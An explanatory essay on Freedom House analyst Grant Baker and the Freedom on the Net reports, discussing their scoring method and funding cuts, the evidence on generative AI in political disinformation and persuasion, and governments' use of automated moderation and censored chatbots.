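# Grant Baker on AI, repression and internet freedom at Freedom House

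## Who is Grant Baker, and which Freedom House reports did he write?

Grant Baker is a digital rights researcher who worked as a technology and democracy analyst at Freedom House, a US nonprofit that has promoted democracy and human rights since 1941. Freedom House publishes *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly study of human rights online, in which its researchers score each country from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). Each edition covers June to May and opens with a signed main essay. Baker helped edit the 2023 edition, whose theme was artificial intelligence (AI), and co-wrote the main essays of 2024 and 2025.

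According to his Freedom House staff page, *Grant Baker*, he came to the job from Beirut, where he had been research manager at SMEX, a digital rights organisation. He had also led CYRILLA, a project in which six organisations catalogue legislation and court cases on internet policy in the Global South. He had been the Lebanon contributor to *Freedom on the Net*, so he had probably drafted scores for the report before he joined the staff and reviewed them. His degree, from Amherst College, is in Asian languages and civilisations with a focus on the Middle East, but at Freedom House he covered Europe and Eurasia. By mid-2026 the organisation listed him as a former analyst.

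### Who signed which edition

Freedom House credits an edition's editors separately from the writers of its main essay. The 2023 essay, "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence", is by Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz and Kian Vesteinsson. Baker is listed fifth among that edition's ten editors in Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023). Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2024) lists him as the third author of "The Struggle for Trust Online", after Funk and Vesteinsson.

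In the essay *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) review fifteen years of data and then discuss three emerging technologies: AI, satellite internet and age verification. Governments press satellite providers such as Starlink to censor and monitor users, as ground networks already do. Vesteinsson and Baker see age verification as a threat to online anonymity, even where a government's aim is to protect children.

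Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, wrote the latest main essay alone.

Baker's shorter pieces are mostly about censorship equipment. He and Vesteinsson published a short version of one article in the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and a longer version, *As Authoritarians Invest in Online Censorship, Democracies Must Meet the Challenge*, in the Ripon Forum. Neither version discusses AI. The article opens in Pakistan, where WhatsApp messages began to vanish in the summer of 2024. The government blamed faulty submarine cables and the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can bypass blocks. Researchers found that the cause was equipment the authorities had installed from a Chinese firm that helps maintain the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system.

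He also wrote *Tunnel Vision* (Baker, Berglund and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of anti-censorship tools and encryption, with four co-authors. He has been a guest author for the law and security site Just Security, according to his biography there (*Grant Baker*). There is little in which he speaks alone, and the clearest example is his remarks in TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* (2025). He called it a concerning trend that half of the 18 countries ranked Free had lost points. He said the First Amendment still kept the internet in the United States diverse and free, but that new restrictions on civic life threatened to stifle digital activism.

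### How Freedom House scores a country

The checklist in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* has 21 questions and nearly 100 sub-questions. Five questions, worth 25 points in total, cover obstacles to access, such as prices and shutdowns. Eight questions, worth 35 points, cover limits on content, and another eight, worth 40, cover violations of users' rights, including arrests and surveillance. Each question is worth three to six points, and a higher score means more freedom. A country with 70 or more points is Free, one with 40 to 69 is Partly Free, and one with 39 or fewer is Not Free. Freedom House's *Methodology Questions* (2023) uses the same bands, so all the editions that Baker worked on share a scale. Scores from before 2019 have to be reversed for comparison, because a low score then meant a free country.

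Until 2024, at least one outside researcher or local group per country, trained by Freedom House, wrote a full report and proposed scores. The contributors for each region then met to criticise and adjust one another's drafts, and Freedom House staff made a final check across all countries.

AI comes up only in sub-questions, such as whether a state buys technology to automate its censorship or whether officials use AI to monitor people online without proper oversight. A government that adopts AI monitoring can therefore lose only some of the six points for state surveillance, and it may have already lost those for other reasons.

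The United States makes a convenient worked example, thanks to a critic. In ITIF's *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), Robert Atkinson and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, went through the country's marks in the 2019 edition. They gave exact points for seven questions:

| Question | Group | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of service providers | Access | 4 | 6 |
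| Independence of regulators | Access | 3 | 4 |
| Manipulation of online information | Content | 2 | 4 |
| Penalties for online activity | User rights | 4 | 6 |
| Anonymity and encryption | User rights | 3 | 4 |
| Companies' help with monitoring | User rights | 4 | 6 |
| Hacking and cyberattacks | User rights | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | | 21 | 33 |

The country lost 12 points on these questions, including seven points in the group on user rights. Full marks on the other fourteen questions would have given it a total score of 88. It needed at least 49 of their 67 points to count as Free.

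More recently, the US scored 76 in 2024 and 73 in both 2025 and 2026, based on the changes Vesteinsson reports. A one-point drop on each of three questions would be enough to produce the three-point fall. Vesteinsson and Baker attribute the fall to growing restrictions on civic space. They say that the Trump administration detained foreign nationals over nonviolent posts, and that two federal agencies threatened or opened politicised investigations of media and technology companies. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) point out in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that losing four more points would move the country into the Partly Free category.

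Points are a poor measure of how bad a year was, though, at least near the bottom of the scale. In 2026 the Iranian authorities cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. Iran's score fell from 13 to 9, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026), and that was the largest fall of any country in the edition. By points alone, Iran's 2026 would look about as bad as America's 2025, because Iran had few points left to lose.

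### What the critics say

Atkinson and McLaughlin's main criticism is that Freedom House's scorers treat ordinary regulation, and ordinary disagreement about it, as a loss of freedom. They complained that the United States lost points over the merger of two telephone companies and the repeal of net neutrality rules, which require networks to treat all traffic alike. They also found some judgements vague, such as the US country report's statement that "many" consumers had only one broadband provider to choose from.

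Freedom House states in its methodology that governments may restrict some rights if the restrictions are necessary, proportionate and open to appeal. Two of the questions that ITIF mocked, on laws against online activities and on people punished for them, now specifically mention activities "protected under international human rights standards", which partly answers the objection. But net neutrality and the price of access are still on the checklist, and ITIF is right that people in democracies can reasonably disagree about telecoms policy. ITIF itself took a side in that disagreement by favouring the merger. The disagreement affects a few points in a rich democracy's score. It doesn't change the finding that China is less free online than the United States, which ITIF does not dispute.

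Another complaint was that the United States lost points because Russia had attacked it. The two sides disagree here about what the index is for. Freedom House rates the conditions people live under, whoever causes them, and readers lose access to a hacked newspaper whether or not the hackers are foreign. This matters to anyone who uses the scores to grade governments. ITIF's charge that scorers had marked the country down for doubtful prosecutions from 2015 or earlier is harder to answer, because each edition is supposed to cover twelve months. A law that has been abused once may still deter people, but in that case scorers should deduct points for the law rather than for the old prosecutions.

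Atkinson and McLaughlin also objected that one analyst with a think-tank background had written the US chapter. In 2020 Freedom House could reply that other researchers and staff reviewed every draft score. That reply is weaker now because the regional meetings stopped in 2025.

The US State Department helped fund *Freedom on the Net* for years, and ITIF wanted the department to stop unless Freedom House changed the index. ITIF itself says the US score had fallen three years in a row while the department was paying. Freedom House states in its *Acknowledgements* (2025) that donors have no influence over the content, and that private American donors pay for all its work on the United States. The falling score is decent evidence that Freedom House scores the United States independently, but it does not settle whether scorers are kinder to American allies than to American adversaries. Testing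 that would require comparing Freedom House's scores with another organization's, country by country.

### The loss of US funding and the smaller sample

The State Department no longer funds the project, which changes the question of its influence. The US government terminated its multiyear grant for the project on 4 March 2025, during a wider freeze on foreign aid. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) quotes an announcement that the freeze ended more than 80 percent of Freedom House's programmes. The organisation also laid off a large part of its staff. Vesteinsson told Iyer and Hendrix that it had also had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers and redesign the project.

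The remaining donors in 2025 included the Dutch foreign ministry, Google, the Internet Society and Proton, a company that sells a VPN. Some have a commercial interest in the subject. The general manager of Proton's VPN business sat on the panel at the launch of the 2026 edition. Hendrix (2026) moderated the panel and transcribed it in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*. Freedom House publicly names these donors, and its statement about its donors applies to them too.

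The cut changed the research more than it changed the tone of the reports. More than 85 outside researchers worked on the 2023 edition and more than 95 on the 2024 edition. In 2025, Freedom House staff did the country research themselves, reviewed the scores, and wrote short summaries instead of full country reports. They still consulted outside experts on most countries' scores, but on only some of the summaries. For 2026, Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries.

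The number of countries rose from 70 in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 2025, with the addition of Chile and the Netherlands, and then fell to 38. The 72 countries of 2025 held 89 percent of the world's internet users, and Vesteinsson put the share for the remaining 38 at about 71 percent. Freedom House chose those 38 to cover a range of regions, types of government and types of internet control. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the 38 are not a random sample of the old list.

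Freedom House has found a global decline in internet freedom for sixteen years in a row, with 2023 the thirteenth and 2024 the fourteenth. In 2025, conditions worsened in 28 countries and improved in 17. Kenya fell furthest, after the authorities shut down the internet for about seven hours during tax protests and arrested hundreds of people. Bangladesh, where an uprising had removed the prime minister, gained most. In 2026, conditions worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8. Iran fell furthest, and Bangladesh again gained most. Conditions worsened in 39 percent of countries in 2025 and 42 percent in 2026, but this doesn't show that the decline became more widespread, because the difference could come entirely from which countries stayed in the report.

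The 2025 figures have changed slightly since publication, presumably because somebody corrected a score or two. On launch day, Freedom House reported 27 declines, and Baker told TechRadar that only two of the Free countries had improved. The essay now lists 28 declines and three Free countries that improved.

Following one country through the years is safer. Georgia scored 77 in the 2021 edition, according to Caucasian Knot's *Countries of Southern Caucasus ahead of Russia in Internet freedom* (2022). In 2026 it dropped into Partly Free, so it had 69 points at most and had lost at least eight. The 2025 change in method is unlikely to explain a drop that large, particularly since the Georgian government was passing laws against foreign-funded groups and punishing insults to officials during those years. The new method could more easily explain a change of two or three points. The US decline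 in 2025 coincided with the change in method, although the detentions behind it are well documented.

### Why the AI figures are not scores

The main essays' figures on AI come from a separate data collection. For the 2023 edition, according to the acknowledgements, Freedom House identified several ways AI had made repression worse and collected information on them across the 70 countries. Staff used the country reports and outside sources such as the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Each figure is the number of countries in which somebody has documented the practice at least once.

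A count of countries is evidence of how widely a practice has spread among governments and parties, but it doesn't measure the practice's volume or effect. For example, Vesteinsson told TechRadar for its article *From age verification to weakening encryption* that authorities in 21 of the 72 countries had tried to block VPNs or similar tools within the past five years. That total counts a government that tried once, briefly and without success, the same as one that blocks VPNs every day. Similarly, a count of AI disinformation would give a country where one party circulated one fake recording that fooled nobody the same weight as a country where such disinformation is widespread.

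The counts are also minimums, and they depend on who is looking. When Freedom House had a paid researcher in nearly every country, someone who read the local language could notice a fabricated clip or an obscure procurement notice. With fewer such researchers, a lower count could mean less repression or just fewer people looking for it. A higher count might only mean that journalists have become better at recognising AI-made material. A clumsy deepfake (a recording or image faked, usually with AI) is easier to recognise than a few hundred competent paragraphs of text.

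## Has generative AI made political disinformation more effective?

Political disinformation was already an industry before chatbots arrived. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) found that progovernment commentators used deceitful or covert tactics to shape online discussion in at least 47 of 70 countries, double the number a decade earlier. Some governments hire public relations firms or social media influencers to do this, which makes their involvement easier to deny. Funk told Hendrix in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression* (2023) that the Kyrgyz government hires high-school students.

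Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, makes false material cheaper to create. The commentators and firms can then spread it through their existing networks. "It's really about that creation part," Funk said in the interview. She and her co-authors expected far more false material online as a result. Whether more people see it, whether it changes their minds, and whether they stop believing genuine news are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

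Funk and her co-authors found that generative AI was used to distort political or social information in at least 16 countries between June 2022 and May 2023. In Nigeria, a manipulated audio clip made an opposition presidential candidate appear to be planning to rig the vote. In Brazil, a deepfake showed a trusted news outlet reporting that President Bolsonaro led the polls. The people responsible were not always in government. Imran Khan, who was out of office and feuding with Pakistan's military, shared an AI-generated video of a woman fearlessly facing riot police.

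Freedom House thought the count of 16 countries was too low. Fact-checkers often can't tell whether AI made something, partly because many AI companies don't require labels, and they struggle to trace a fake to its maker. Freedom House was probably right, but even a complete count would not measure how effective the disinformation was.

### Two cases from 2023

In early 2023, Venezuelan state media distributed videos in which newsreaders from an international English-language channel praised the government. The channel did not exist, and the newsreaders were avatars reading a script, made with an online tool from the British company Synthesia. Vesteinsson told Hendrix that the videos gave a favourable picture of a collapsing economy and "could meaningfully shape people's perceptions". That is possible, but neither he nor the essay offers viewing figures or any sign that Venezuelans believed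 them. Funk and colleagues also mention Wolf News, another invented station, whose videos carried propaganda for the Chinese Communist Party to American audiences. The research firm Graphika linked Synthesia to that campaign too. Those videos were poorly made and reached few people.

On 21 November 2023, Freedom House corrected its account of the Venezuelan case, noting that Synthesia had not created the broadcast from the invented channel, House of News Español. Clients had made it with the company's tool, which Synthesia said violated its terms of service. Synthesia sells a general-purpose product and failed to stop a customer from misusing it, so better checks on customers might help. Such checks would not help against Team Jorge, an Israeli firm described in the same essay, because it is a willing participant that reportedly runs fake accounts for paying clients.

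In the other case, recordings leaked in April 2023 captured Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official in the ruling party of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues. He said the recordings were machine-generated, but independent researchers determined that at least one was authentic. This is an example of the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get when fakes are so common that they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. A politician can benefit this way without having any AI software, because people only need to know that convincing fakes exist.

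Thiagarajan's denial could still be partly true, since the researchers' finding about "at least one" recording does not rule out that another was doctored. Funk and colleagues also don't report how many people believed him. The case shows that politicians try this defence, but other evidence is needed to show how well it works.

### The revision of 2024

The 2023 essay predicted that the dangers of AI-assisted disinformation "will skyrocket" as people find ways round chatbots' safeguards. The next year was a good test, because 41 of the 72 countries Freedom House studied held or prepared for national elections. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024), in *The Struggle for Trust Online*, reported that people had frequently used generative AI to create false and misleading content. In Rwanda, for example, a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages in support of President Kagame. But they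 found that AI did not yet seem to have "dramatically enhanced the impact of influence operations", the organised and usually covert campaigns to sway opinion, and they judged its effect on election results to be minimal.

They had two main pieces of evidence. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had thwarted groups with ties to Russia, China, Iran and Israel that were trying to use ChatGPT in their campaigns. The campaigns were otherwise conventional and failed to get much reach or engagement. The European Digital Media Observatory, a fact-checking and research body that the EU set up, found generative AI in only about 4 percent of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections.

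OpenAI can observe only its own users, and it has a commercial interest in reporting that misuse of its product had little effect. The observatory's figure is a share of narratives, not of views, and fact-checkers miss some AI-written text. But even if they had missed two out of every three AI cases, the true share would still be only about 12 percent.

Funk and colleagues acknowledged a "major research gap" in detecting such campaigns and in spotting AI within them. Platforms had made this work harder. X banned nearly all automated collection of its posts in September 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. "Minimal impact" is best read as meaning that nobody had found a large effect, not that anyone had measured a small one.

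Interviews from two of that year's elections help to explain why deepfakes were less common than expected. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Taiwan and 37 in India. Most were fact-checkers, journalists, researchers or officials, and in India they also included consultants and influencers who made political content. Those whose job was to catch fakes had expected deceptive videos of candidates but saw few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or ruin a reputation. Those risks deter people with a reputation to protect, but they would do little to restrain a foreign agency.

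The interviewees did see AI make propagandists more efficient. It helped them work across languages and reword one message many times, so that a hundred accounts could post it without appearing to copy one another. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) explains why that could matter. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have met it before (the illusory truth effect), and campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same text in many places.

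By 2025, Vesteinsson and Baker of Freedom House had also concluded that AI's effect was on efficiency. They wrote that it had lowered the cost of influence operations by helping to automate them. Before Ghana's presidential election of December 2024, a network of automated accounts promoted the governing New Patriotic Party on several platforms with messages written by ChatGPT. The source for this example is again OpenAI, and the essay does not report whether Ghanaians took any notice of the accounts.

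Their other case is more serious. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, influencers and commenters linked to the Indian and Pakistani governments posted large amounts of inflammatory AI-generated content. Vesteinsson and Baker say it drowned out reliable news. This claim about reach is much bolder than anything in the 2024 essay, but they give no measurement to support it. It is plausible, since a fake may need to last only a few hours to be effective in a fast-moving crisis.

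They also report that, of the 21 questions in the index, the one on content manipulation has had the largest drop in score over fifteen years. It would be a mistake to blame AI for much of that decline, because the same question already had the largest drop in the 2023 edition's ten-year comparison, and consumer chatbots had existed for only the last few months of that period.

### What AI changed at a Russian propaganda site

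Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared a real propaganda outlet before and after its operators adopted AI. The outlet, DC Weekly, posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. Around 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles instead. The researchers could date the switch because the operators left some of the model's notes in the published text. One note said that the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, as instructed.

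The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period beforehand. Output had slumped in the two months just before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated AI's effect. The range of topics also widened, because the operators could now take an article from a mainstream outlet and have the model add the slant. Wack and colleagues admit that something else, such as the site's budget, may have changed in the same month.

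In a test of persuasion, 880 American adults saw articles about the war in Ukraine. Ten of the articles dated from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' main claims. The older set did so slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

So AI gave the operators more propaganda of about the same quality. That was a good result for them, since the older articles were largely written by people who write partisan news for a living, but it isn't evidence of wider reach. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated one false story the site helped to spread, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. But Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the mass of recycled articles served mainly to make the site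 look real. If they are right, a test of how persuasive each article is would miss much of AI's value to the operation.

Exposure did not stop the operators, who soon launched similar sites. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,646 French articles from Storm-1516, also called CopyCop, a Russia-linked campaign that relies on AI. The articles were vaguer, more negative and more subjective than mainstream French journalism, and they cited fewer sources. Tests suggested that the campaign had used Meta's Llama 3 models and also models from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download Llama 3 and run it privately, without Meta seeing the requests. Even a large campaign run this way would not appear in a disclosure such as OpenAI's of May 2024.

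### How far chatbots move opinions

Unlike a propaganda article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

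| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. The debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders.

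The reason seems to be volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching. That fits the DC Weekly result quite well. In both studies AI could produce a lot of competent text very fast, but it had no special rhetorical skill.

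In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think. They had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, for seven minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Signing meant going to a separate website and giving a name and email address. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign might therefore gain more from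 using AI to get its supporters to act than from using it to convert its opponents.

These effects are large and hard to reconcile with the view that AI makes no difference to persuasion. They don't contradict the 2024 essay, though, because the researchers paid people to take part, and few voters will spend seven minutes arguing with a propagandist's chatbot unpaid. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. The participants also discussed ordinary causes and policies, so the results show how well AI argues but are only indirect evidence of how well it would convince people of a fabricated scandal.

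### AI in open election campaigning

Candidates already have the audience that covert operations struggle to find. Funk and colleagues report that in the race for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, accounts tied to the Trump and DeSantis campaigns attacked the rival candidate with videos containing AI-generated material. One video mixed three genuine photographs of Donald Trump and Anthony Fauci with three fake images of them hugging. Fauci had led the federal response to COVID-19 and was deeply unpopular with critics of pandemic restrictions. Viewers who recognised one of the genuine photographs had some reason to trust the fake images beside it.

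Other campaign uses are harder to call disinformation. Funk and colleagues describe how Imran Khan's party in Pakistan had an AI avatar deliver speeches that he had written in prison. The words were his own, so it makes little sense to count the avatar alongside the Fauci images. In Argentina, Sergio Massa's camp posted an AI-manipulated video of his opponent, Javier Milei, talking about a market in human organs, to mock something Milei had said earlier. Prabowo Subianto, who won Indonesia's presidential election, used an avatar to recast himself as a cuddly cat lover. Funk and colleagues object that this covered up credible allegations of human rights abuses from his time as a military commander.

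Prabowo won, but the essay offers no evidence of how many votes the avatar brought him, so his win doesn't show whether any of this works better than older campaign advertising.

### Trust, and fakes that need not convince

Funk and colleagues argued in 2023 that deepfakes do harm even when people quickly expose them, because they wear down trust in democratic processes and lead activists and journalists to censor themselves. The experiments on persuasion cannot test this claim, since a person may reject every fake they see and still come to doubt genuine reports. Freedom House's evidence for these harms comes from individual cases.

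Some of those cases are better evidence of harm than of AI's role in it. During Turkey's 2023 election, a widely shared video falsely showed a banned Kurdish militant group backing the opposition candidate. Its makers had merely spliced clips together. President Erdoğan defended it as substantially true, though he seemed to accept that it might have been doctored. Sexual deepfakes are a clearer example of harm that AI makes easier. The 2023 essay mentions the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub and the American disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, both targets of pornographic fakes. People make such material to humiliate women and drive them out of public life, and it can do that even if viewers don't think it is real.

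In the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson discusses AI-made content mainly through the laws against it and does not estimate how many people it misleads. He describes a case in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, which had made it a crime to use AI to imitate a person without permission or to spread disinformation intentionally, with an exemption for journalism. In May 2026 the authorities used this law to detain two online journalists, apparently for covering a gang's video that accused the state's governor of corruption. The governor called the video AI-generated. Vesteinsson does not say whether it was, so it is unclear whether this is a true case of the liar's dividend. In Tamil Nadu, Thiagarajan could only ask the public to disbelieve the recordings, whereas the authorities in San Luis Potosí arrested people who had reported on the disputed video.

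## How do governments use AI for censorship and surveillance?

Arresting journalists, as the authorities in San Luis Potosí did, attracts attention. A government can also have a platform's software delete a post or make sure that a chatbot avoids the subject. Funk and colleagues described both methods in their 2023 essay and added that a chatbot can reproduce censorship from its training text, even if no official orders it.

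### Making platforms automate removal

Automated moderation uses software, often machine learning, to find and remove posts without a person reading each one. Large platforms use it voluntarily. Funk and colleagues accept that it has good uses, such as sparing human moderators from images of child abuse, but object to laws that turn it against political, social or religious speech. Some governments order companies to use it, while others set removal deadlines so short that, according to the essay, companies can meet them only by automating.

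They counted at least 22 such countries out of 70. The figure is 21 in the key findings on the report's web page but 22 in the essay below them. Funk and colleagues give 22 in both places in the PDF edition. *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), a summary Freedom House published the day after the report, also gives 22. Freedom House doesn't explain the difference in any of these, but 21 is probably an older figure that nobody updated.

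According to the key findings, the laws push platforms to remove "disfavored" speech. The essay is worded more carefully. It counts countries that require automation, then adds that "many" countries ban speech that human rights standards protect. Automation could therefore serve political censorship in fewer than 22 countries.

India is the main example. In early 2023 the government ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access in India to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, ran the state. Funk and colleagues say that India's IT Rules then required both platforms to scan for posts sharing the film. Funk went further in an interview with TIME (2023), saying that the platforms now had to remove every post that even mentioned it, without a new order, which she called "censorship in perpetuity".

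The rule is narrower than that. Under the text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, large platforms "shall endeavour to deploy" automated tools or other mechanisms to find certain material. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* lists this material as depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and information identical to something already blocked by official order. The rule would therefore cover a second upload of the documentary but not a review of it. Finding exact copies doesn't take sophisticated AI, since software can compare a file's digital fingerprint with that of the banned original. The essay also lists public order, decency and morality among the subjects that platforms must moderate with AI, but those look more like grounds on which officials can order a removal.

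The government had considered a stronger rule. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, quotes a 2018 draft under which platforms "shall deploy" automated tools. The final version only requires them to try. A company with a large business in India may not want to test that distinction in court, so Funk and colleagues could be right about what happens in practice even though they overstate what the rule requires.

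Indian law has been closer to their description since February 2026. Platforms must now use automated tools or an equivalent to stop users from creating or spreading unlawful AI-generated content, according to *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026), a note by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The new rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content that the authorities flag. This applies to more than AI fakes, because officials can order the removal of anything they consider illegal under any Indian law, the German broadcaster DW reports.

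Vesteinsson supports the rules' requirement that platforms label AI-generated content. But he shares Indian civil society groups' concern that three hours is too short to assess a complaint carefully, and that platforms will delete journalism and satire to be safe. Although the rules were written to control AI-generated content, the short deadline gives platforms a strong reason to use more AI to remove speech of every kind.

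Under regulations from August 2022, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security can block a platform that fails to remove "toxic" content within a day of being notified. Funk and colleagues say that companies can meet this deadline only through automation. That depends on how many notices the ministry sends, which Funk and colleagues don't report, because a small team could deal with twenty in a day. But the authorities also later explicitly demanded that companies use AI, and they have reportedly made Meta remove all criticism of certain Communist Party officials, which Meta can't do by answering notices one at a time.

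The Nigerian case is much weaker. A code of practice from October 2022 gives companies 48 hours to act on a notice from a government agency, which is long enough for a person to review a post. The government introduced the code after blocking Twitter for seven months for deleting a post in which President Buhari appeared to threaten separatists with violence. Funk and colleagues say it is unclear how far the code has been enforced since President Tinubu's election in February 2023. If Nigeria is one of the 22, the count includes at least one country where the law may have barely changed how platforms moderate.

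### Controlling what chatbots say

People in Beijing can use a chatbot trained on the global internet to get information from blocked websites. In February 2023 Chinese regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store to comply with local rules.

The authorities then decided which domestic products could replace the foreign ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, approved 41 suppliers of generative AI in June 2023, and five chatbots became available to the public that August. Developers must ensure that their products adhere to "core socialist values". They must also ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, as the Communist Party defines those terms. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, refused to answer questions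 about Tiananmen Square, where the army killed thousands of people after the protests of 1989. Funk and colleagues also found that Chinese chatbots repeated the Party's claims about Taiwan.

Freedom House says in its summary that Russia and Vietnam have also acted to make chatbots reinforce censorship, but the 2023 essay has much less evidence for those countries. Vietnamese officials warned citizens that ChatGPT smears the Party, and Russian companies, including Yandex, launched their own chatbots, though neither is an example of a censored answer.

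### Censorship learned from the training data

Funk and colleagues cite early research indicating that chatbots reflect censorship in their training data, and they list Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts among the scholars who influenced the essay. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. They used each to train word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. In the Baidu embeddings, words for democracy and freedom were close to less flattering adjectives than in the Wikipedia embeddings. Software that used the embeddings to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative showed the same difference.

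The software picked up its slant on democracy from its training text, without instructions from any official. A foreign developer who used Baidu Baike as a convenient source of Chinese text would unintentionally get the same slant. But word embeddings are far simpler than chatbots, which learn from much more varied text and then get further training from their developers. The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how large the effect is in current models.

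In a more recent experiment, in November 2025, Gazzetta, a lab that studies media resilience, found that DeepSeek's chatbot had more information than Gemini or ChatGPT about labour organising in China, but suppressed it more aggressively. Vesteinsson and Baker describe the experiment in *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, an article that Just Security published in March 2026. The result suggests that missing information is not this chatbot's main problem, since censored training data alone should have left it with less information than the others. More likely, DeepSeek added the suppression later, through further training or a filter on the answers. The article doesn't give the number of questions or the refusal rate, so the result doesn't show how often the chatbot suppresses information, or whether it does so on other subjects.

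Whether such censorship spreads abroad depends on how the developer imposed it. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and run. A filter on the company's website doesn't affect downloaded copies, but they keep any refusals trained into the model and any slant from the training data. Users can see when a model refuses and retrain it, but they may never notice a slant. Gazzetta's result, as Vesteinsson and Baker report it, is about the chatbot, so it doesn't show how much of the restraint a foreign company would import with the model.

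### The digital dictator's dilemma

Undemocratic leaders benefit from controlling the internet, but they risk public anger when people notice the controls. Funk and colleagues call this the "digital dictator's dilemma" and think automated censorship may ease it. When a government blocks a whole platform, every user notices and can guess who is responsible. But if software deletes one post within seconds, its potential readers never know it existed, and the writer may blame the platform. A chatbot's slanted answer is even harder to notice, because the user still gets a reply.

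This argument is sensible, but the essay doesn't measure public anger under either kind of censorship. It does describe two cases in which sophisticated censorship failed under pressure. During the Chinese protests of November 2022, people got around the censors with hashtags such as "A4", after the size of the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up. Software that looks for known forbidden phrases will miss new ones. In Iran, mass protests overwhelmed an advanced censorship system in 2022 and 2023, and the authorities cut off service instead.

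Funk and colleagues therefore expected governments to keep using cruder methods. In the year they studied, a record 41 governments blocked websites carrying political, social or religious content, 45 forced the removal of content, and 16 restricted internet connections. Later editions support this expectation. Vesteinsson and Baker cite research finding that some Chinese provinces blocked online content at up to ten times the scale of the national Great Firewall.

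By May 2026, during Iran's long internet shutdown, telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which gave customers who agreed to surveillance access to the global internet at five times the usual price. This two-tier system had little to do with AI, but Vesteinsson argues that it let the government keep its hold on information while still catering to the country's elites. The Russian government now keeps a list of approved services that internet providers should maintain during shutdowns.

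AI also helps people get around censorship. Funk and colleagues thought that chatbots such as ChatGPT might bring banned information into closed countries, although they noted that people once had the same hope for news websites and social media. Freedom House mentions algorithms that researchers train against real censors in China, Iran and Kazakhstan to find new ways around their blocks. TIME names one such system, Geneva.

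### AI sovereignty

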